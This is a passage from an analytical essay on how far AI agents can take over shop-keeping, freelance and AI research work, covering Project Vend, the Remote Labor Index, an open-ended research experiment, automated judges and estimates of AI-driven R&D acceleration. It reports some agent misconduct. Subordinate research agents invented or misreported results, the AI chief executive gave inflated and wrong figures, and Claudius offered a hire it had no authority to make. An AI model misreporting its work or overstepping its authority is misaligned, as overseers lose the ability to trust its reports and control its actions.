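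The business opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. With the procedure, its prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. This supports the proponents, because a written rule partly replaced a shopkeeper's experience. It is hard to say how much the procedure helped, though, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the trial, and the employees were getting tired of haggling.

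The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic says it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as expected of two agents based on the same model. Clothius did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

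### Freelance work and office work

Anthropic's employees were having fun with their shop, but paying clients want correct work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test made from 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had already completed. The projects include floor plans, advertisements and data analysis, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the brief and the client's files and has to deliver finished work. Three trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

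| Date | Best agent | Projects done well enough | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Up to $30 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to $150 and 24 hours per project, with a critic agent |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Up to 24 hours and a set budget per project |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By then the center, which developed the index with Scale Labs, had moved the models to better harnesses and added a second agent that inspected each piece of work and sent it back for revision, so better models don't account for the whole increase. The November result comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen. The next best models were far behind, with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent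 for GPT-6 Astra.

The center says the best score doubles every three months, which matches the table. That pace can't last, because the score would pass 100 percent within another four months.

People had done part of the work before the agents started. Scale Labs chose the 240 projects from 550, keeping those that were complete and reproducible and excluding any that required physical labor, direct contact with the client or a long wait to see whether the work had succeeded. Freelancers often have to find out what a client wants, but in these projects the brief had to state it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

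The research organization Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context for themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong then tested six models, including the newer versions of both, and none met Epoch's standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

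### Two unpublished research questions

Research is harder to specify than a floor plan, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data that no longer resembles the data it is suited to. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up.

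Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, extra credits for experiments, and access to the open web. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. People wrote the questions and set the budgets, and during the runs they also worked around a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

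The agents did the rest of the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and, in one case, repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nearly all expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original researchers reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this conclusion "a huge leap".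 Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Supervision between agents worked better when there was a definite fact to check. The researchers found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the coordinating agent had caught all five.

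Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own favored approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. To check whether the model or harness had limited the results, they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and still didn't make an original contribution. Models released since then may do better.

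### What makes a signature count

When an employee reported thefts from Claudius's fridge, the agent offered that employee a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Another employee then pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone. A more capable agent would have known the minimum wage, but it still wouldn't have had the authority to hire.

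The philosopher John Searle explains this kind of right in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A wall keeps people out because it is high. If it crumbles to a line of stones, it keeps them out only if they still recognize it as a boundary. Searle calls a function that depends on such recognition a status function. It has the form "X counts as Y in context C", and the status brings rights and duties. For example, a certain piece of paper counts as money in the United States, and a certain person's signature counts as the company's agreement.

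A mistake by Claudius showed how much depends on whether people recognize an AI's decisions. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company supported the name "Big Dawg", then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment didn't recognize the result and gave the post to Seymour Cash, as they had planned.

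Recognition also does not always match quality. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A paper that one committee accepts is still a NeurIPS paper, even if the other would have rejected it. An AI can therefore have a good paper rejected or a poor one accepted.

Proponents can answer that an AI doesn't need standing of its own because people and companies can lend it theirs. The law already allows much of this. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because a program took part in making it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". No one has to review the transaction at the time, and the "person" may be a company. So a firm could let 10,000 copies of a model make purchases at once, and every purchase could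 bind the firm.

That removes the need for a human signature on each contract, but somebody still has to be bound by the contract. If an agent orders 1,000 tungsten cubes by mistake, the supplier will want payment from the company, so the company has a reason to limit what the agent may do. Anthropic let Claudius set prices and sell goods but made it ask before buying. In one case the agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, banned such contracts. Better legal knowledge would have prevented this mistake, and a company might then allow its agents more freedom, but they would still be acting on the company's authority, which it could withdraw.

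The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that under some US state laws, someone could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that puts a program in control, and then withdraw, leaving a company without human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Even if they did, the program would no longer need an owner's permission but would need recognition from more parties, including a state to register the company, a bank to open an account and courts to enforce its contracts.

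Some roles are also harder to lend than a buyer's. Patients rely on a doctor's license partly because a medical board has examined the doctor and can suspend them. Similarly, the international code for autonomous ships keeps a human captain responsible for a vessel that software steers. In such cases, an AI could do most of the work and leave a person to sign, as long as the signer doesn't have to redo it. If the signer approves everything without looking, the work goes faster, but the signature no longer shows that a competent person has checked it.

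### Profits as an outer measure

An AI system has the authority to do what others allow it to do. That doesn't mean its plans are good, and the system can't show that they are by agreeing with itself.

Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that an automated firm would still need profits and losses, an argument he takes from Gwern Branwen. A firm's managers choose among plans with internal measures, such as sales targets and forecasts. These are quick to use, but they can drift from what they are supposed to represent, and a manager who relies only on them won't notice. The firm therefore needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on its own opinion. Profits and losses are a slower measure, but a firm that keeps making things nobody wants will eventually run out of money, however well it scores on its own targets.

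Project Vend shows this kind of drift on a small scale. The number of discounts made Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, look successful, but refunds and store credits also affected the shop's income. Some nights Seymour Cash and the other agent, Claudius, exchanged increasingly ecstatic messages for hours. In one exchange, Seymour Cash celebrated going from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the business was largely a small fridge in an office, and Claudius called the message perfect. Anthropic says better instructions eventually stopped these conversations, but people had to notice the problem first.

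Profits aren't a complete measure either. The problem with the onion contract wouldn't have shown up in the agents' profits until someone objected, and a company can make money by harming people who aren't its customers. Gwern's argument requires only that the outer measure stay independent of the planner's beliefs.

### Simulated customers and regulators

Proponents can answer that an AI could simulate much of this feedback instead of waiting for it. Patel imagines an AI chief executive that works out how the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, would respond if Google bought eBay, and then evaluates 1,000 alternative strategies in five minutes.

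A simple calculation shows what this would gain. Suppose the plans' real values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ_V of $1 million, and the simulator's errors follow another with a standard deviation σ_E, also $1 million. If a plan looks better than average by an amount S, the best estimate of how much better it really is, V, is

E[V | S] = S × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

With these figures, the estimate is half of S. The best-looking of 1,000 plans will appear about $4.6 million better than average but turn out about $2.3 million better, because the chief executive has partly selected it for errors in its favor. With a million plans, the figures are about $6.9 million and $3.4 million. Simulating more plans therefore finds better ones, as Patel expects, but the chosen plan also falls further short of its forecast.

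To correct for this, the firm has to know σ_E, which it can learn only by comparing forecasts with real results. The calculation also makes the simulator look better than it is, because it treats the errors as random. A simulator based on the false assumption that customers don't mind waiting will overrate every plan with slow delivery, and running it longer won't correct the error.

The Center for AI Safety ran into this kind of problem when it tried to replace its human evaluators with a simulated client. The automated judge opened each piece of work in the appropriate program and decided whether a client would accept it. After the researchers calibrated it on four older agents, its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3 percent. But when they gave it work from newer models, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. People had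 therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the projects it approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to discover this, and the center says current agents are weak at operating the software needed to do so.

The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so a developer could use it to tell whether a new version is better than the last. But it became less accurate in absolute terms as the models improved, which is a problem for a tool meant to guide rapid improvement. Recalibrating it would require people to grade some of the new work.

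The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave a more encouraging result, since the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs already had a simulated vending business for testing models, but Anthropic says it opened a real shop partly because "simulations only get you so far". In the real shop, a customer rigged a vote to rename the chief executive, which a simulation would not necessarily have included.

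Even if Google could simulate the Federal Trade Commission and perfectly predict that the commission would let it buy eBay, Google would still need the commission's permission. But the simulation could help Google avoid proposing a deal that would fail.

### Whether AI research needs either

An intelligence explosion depends more on AI research than on AI-run shops. Proponents can argue that this research needs unusually little from outside, because a company can test a new training method on its own computers without customers or a license, and may have a result within hours.

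Several recent successes fit this description. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports Anthropic's claims that Claude Fable 5.2 produced a working operating system in eight days, using more than 1,000 agents, and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are the developer's own demonstrations, but the agents could have learned whether they were succeeding without asking anyone, because a program can check the proof and they could test whether the operating system started.

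OpenAI's figures are more mixed. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing software for running models. People can usually test software quickly, so fast feedback alone doesn't make a task easy for an agent. OpenAI also says that agents still struggle with research judgment and that work that appears finished can need substantial correction.

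The rejected papers don't clearly support either side. The agents could run experiments quickly, received critical reviews and had money left, so a lack of feedback or funding doesn't explain why they gave up on their best ideas. They seem to have lacked judgment, which a better model might have, and to that extent their failure doesn't support the argument from embeddedness. But they also couldn't tell when a question had been properly answered, and the people who could tell had spent months working on it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company may not need much research of this kind. They don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on answering open-ended questions and how much on improving a known score.

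Needing people's permission does little to limit AI research as long as a company wants the research to continue. In these trials, people gave the agents accounts, computers and budgets, and granted the research agents an extra day. A company that expected to profit could give far more. It would still decide which experiments run on its computers and whether to release the result, and a government might restrict either decision.

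The need for an outside measure is harder to dismiss. A test score is an internal measure too, and Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular tests. They add that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its list of benchmark successes. An AI system that improved its successors only by such scores could make rapid progress on the tests and much less on the work the tests are meant to represent. Developers can guard against this by periodically having people try new models on real work, as the Remote Labor Index and Epoch do. Between those trials, the agents could run thousands of experiments without consulting anyone. How long they can safely continue depends on how soon the scores stop reflecting performance on real work, and the automated client's scores went from roughly right to nearly three times too high within a few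 model releases.

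## How much partial absorption would speed up AI research

An AI that runs experiments for weeks without consulting anyone has still taken over only part of AI research. People choose most of the questions, review code, allocate computers and judge whether a result means anything. Once the AI does its part quickly, the pace of research depends mainly on how long the remaining work takes.

### Amdahl's law

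The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. In what engineers now call Amdahl's law, a share p of a job becomes s times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so a faster AI could never raise the total speed-up above 10 times.

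The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. To take invented figures, suppose engineers spend 30 hours writing a program and 10 reviewing it, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The job then takes 13 hours instead of 40, and review's share of the time rises from a quarter to more than three quarters.

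### A guess about faster researchers

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this implies that about 1.9 percent of the work doesn't speed up. In a 1,000-day project, 981 days of work would take about one day, and the other 19 would still take 19.

The estimate is very sensitive to that small remainder. If it were 10 percent instead of 1.9, the same researchers would progress only about ten times as fast. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the figure of 50, so the 1.9 percent is an assumption behind his guess and isn't evidence for it.

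He also guesses that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's research at most fivefold. A fivefold speedup would imply that computing makes up about 80 percent of the work, so thinking couldn't make up 98 percent of the same project. But the fast thinkers would run smaller experiments, so the share p depends on how people organize the research.

Amdahl's law gives a firm ceiling on the speedup only if the work stays the same. A laboratory can drop a task, replace it, or do it while something else is running. Satellite receivers, for example, made the bearing takers' task unnecessary rather than faster. The remaining work can also grow, as it does when faster coding produces more code to review.

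### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much the AI contributed, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

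According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

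The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose Claude leads 26 percent of the work, measured by time, and shares 64 percent with people, while the remaining 10 percent stays at its old speed. If the work Claude leads goes 20 times as fast and the shared work goes 1.5 times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.9 times as fast. If the shared work goes three times as fast instead, research as a whole goes about 3.1 times as fast.

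A more direct estimate came on November 5 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Their main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

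METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of it to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. The benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. It publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major model. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. It put the speed-up at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. These figures don't show that the pace itself rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks, because METR included data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

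Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

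### One speed-up with several explanations

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considers this very weak evidence, because staff gave quick answers in informal polls and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's earlier post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar objection to a claimed fourfold gain. Its best guess, with low confidence, was that the model had sped up staff's work by a factor of about 1.55.

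If the pace of AI research doubles and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the same figure could result from many combinations of how much of the work AI speeds up and how much faster that work becomes.

| Share of work accelerated | Speed-up of that share | Total speed-up | Ceiling if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
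| 48% | 12 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 89% | 2 | 1.8 | 9 |

The first row assumes the employees are right. In that case, AI already provides nearly all the speedup it can without taking over more of the work, and a much better model would add little. In the last row, AI gives modest help with almost everything, so a better model could bring large gains. This is only an illustration, because the employees compared their work with and without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace. But it shows why both sides can find encouragement in the same doubling.

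METR saw no sign of an important bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, which would favor the last row. But it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

### From a speed-up to a loop

Even a large speed-up in AI research does not necessarily lead to ever-larger gains. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number to measure whether an improvement grows or fades from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose a gain of 10 points improves research enough to produce a further gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20 points. If each gain were instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains would keep growing. In Burtsev's basic model,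 more productive research can speed up progress without changing which of these happens.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether the loop is strong enough. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

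They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithms become more efficient when a developer needs less computing power to train an equally capable model. By the estimates they use, efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Effort has therefore had to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling, which makes the return to research 1.

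The third term is about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly that period Anthropic's engineers came to report a fourfold gain from using Claude. That is about 9 percent per point, so seven points would multiply research effort by only about 1.9, short of 3. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure were 1.55, the gain per point would be under 3 percent.

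On this evidence, the loop wasn't sustaining itself. But the calculation averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop could soon be strong enough to sustain itself. The newer self-reports are a reason to check again. The Indian Express says the claimed twelvefold gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both figures were accurate, and the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher, the gain per point would be above the threshold. METR's doubts about the polls apply here too.

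### A loop that needs few institutions

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept Amdahl's law, because the explosion depends on how much AI research is left for humans to do, even if courts and hospitals stay as slow as they are now. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and only the narrow ones have to feed back into research.

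AI could then improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that a program can check. Its progress in messier work could stay slow without delaying the next training run. This narrow loop is the proponents' best answer to the argument from embeddedness, because it makes most of society's institutions irrelevant to the pace of AI research. Some observers think the loop is already close. thezvi reads METR's findings as a sign that, by a naive extrapolation, AI could fully automate its own improvement within a year.

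Skeptics can reply that the unabsorbed part sets the pace even inside this small loop. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, and AI improves only the second. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process 100 times as efficient raises A to 0.99, and by Amdahl's law no further improvement to that process can raise A above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also starts to improve the first process. The rejected research papers suggest that judging which questions are worth pursuing could be part of the first process.

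The problems may also get harder. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry sustained its rate of progress only by adding far more labor and money. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth needs strong evidence that AI will be an exception. Proponents can answer that copies of an AI would provide the extra labor, but both the copies and their experiments would need computers.

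The need for computing power means AI research would still depend on some outside institutions. Past improvements in algorithms have often helped large models most, so the same ideas might help much less without more computing power. Adding computing power requires chips, electricity, investors and building permits. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A company could still make a lot of progress with the computers it already has, especially if AI finds better ways to use them.

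Looking at only one company could also make the loop seem weaker than it is. Burtsev finds that when organizations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organization would be on its own.

### How to tell the two readings apart

A company could record how long each stage of a research project takes, from the first question to a result its researchers accept. The stages would include thinking and coding, waiting for computers, and human review. If waiting and review took as many days with each new model as with the last, the skeptics would be right that those stages set the pace. If they took less time with each new model, AI would be absorbing or bypassing the rest of the work too.

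A randomized trial could test the strength of the loop by giving some teams an older model and others a newer one, with the same computing budget. Judges wouldn't know which model each team had used. By the calibration above, a model 5 ECI points better would have to make a team slightly more than twice as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying researchers and computing power at random, but note that this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, extra copies of an AI might not achieve much either.

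To find out whether the acceleration is narrow, researchers would also have to test the same models on work that no program can grade, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If the models improved quickly at AI research but slowly on those projects, that would be consistent with narrow acceleration, while slow improvement on both would be consistent with the skeptics' view.

Outsiders can't do most of this without the companies' help. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that most of it came from patchy, voluntary disclosures. METR has since had much better access, and Anthropic plans to release its own analysis. Figures for how long each stage takes might reveal less about Anthropic's training methods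 than the evidence it redacted would, while helping outsiders much more to see which stage limits the overall speed.
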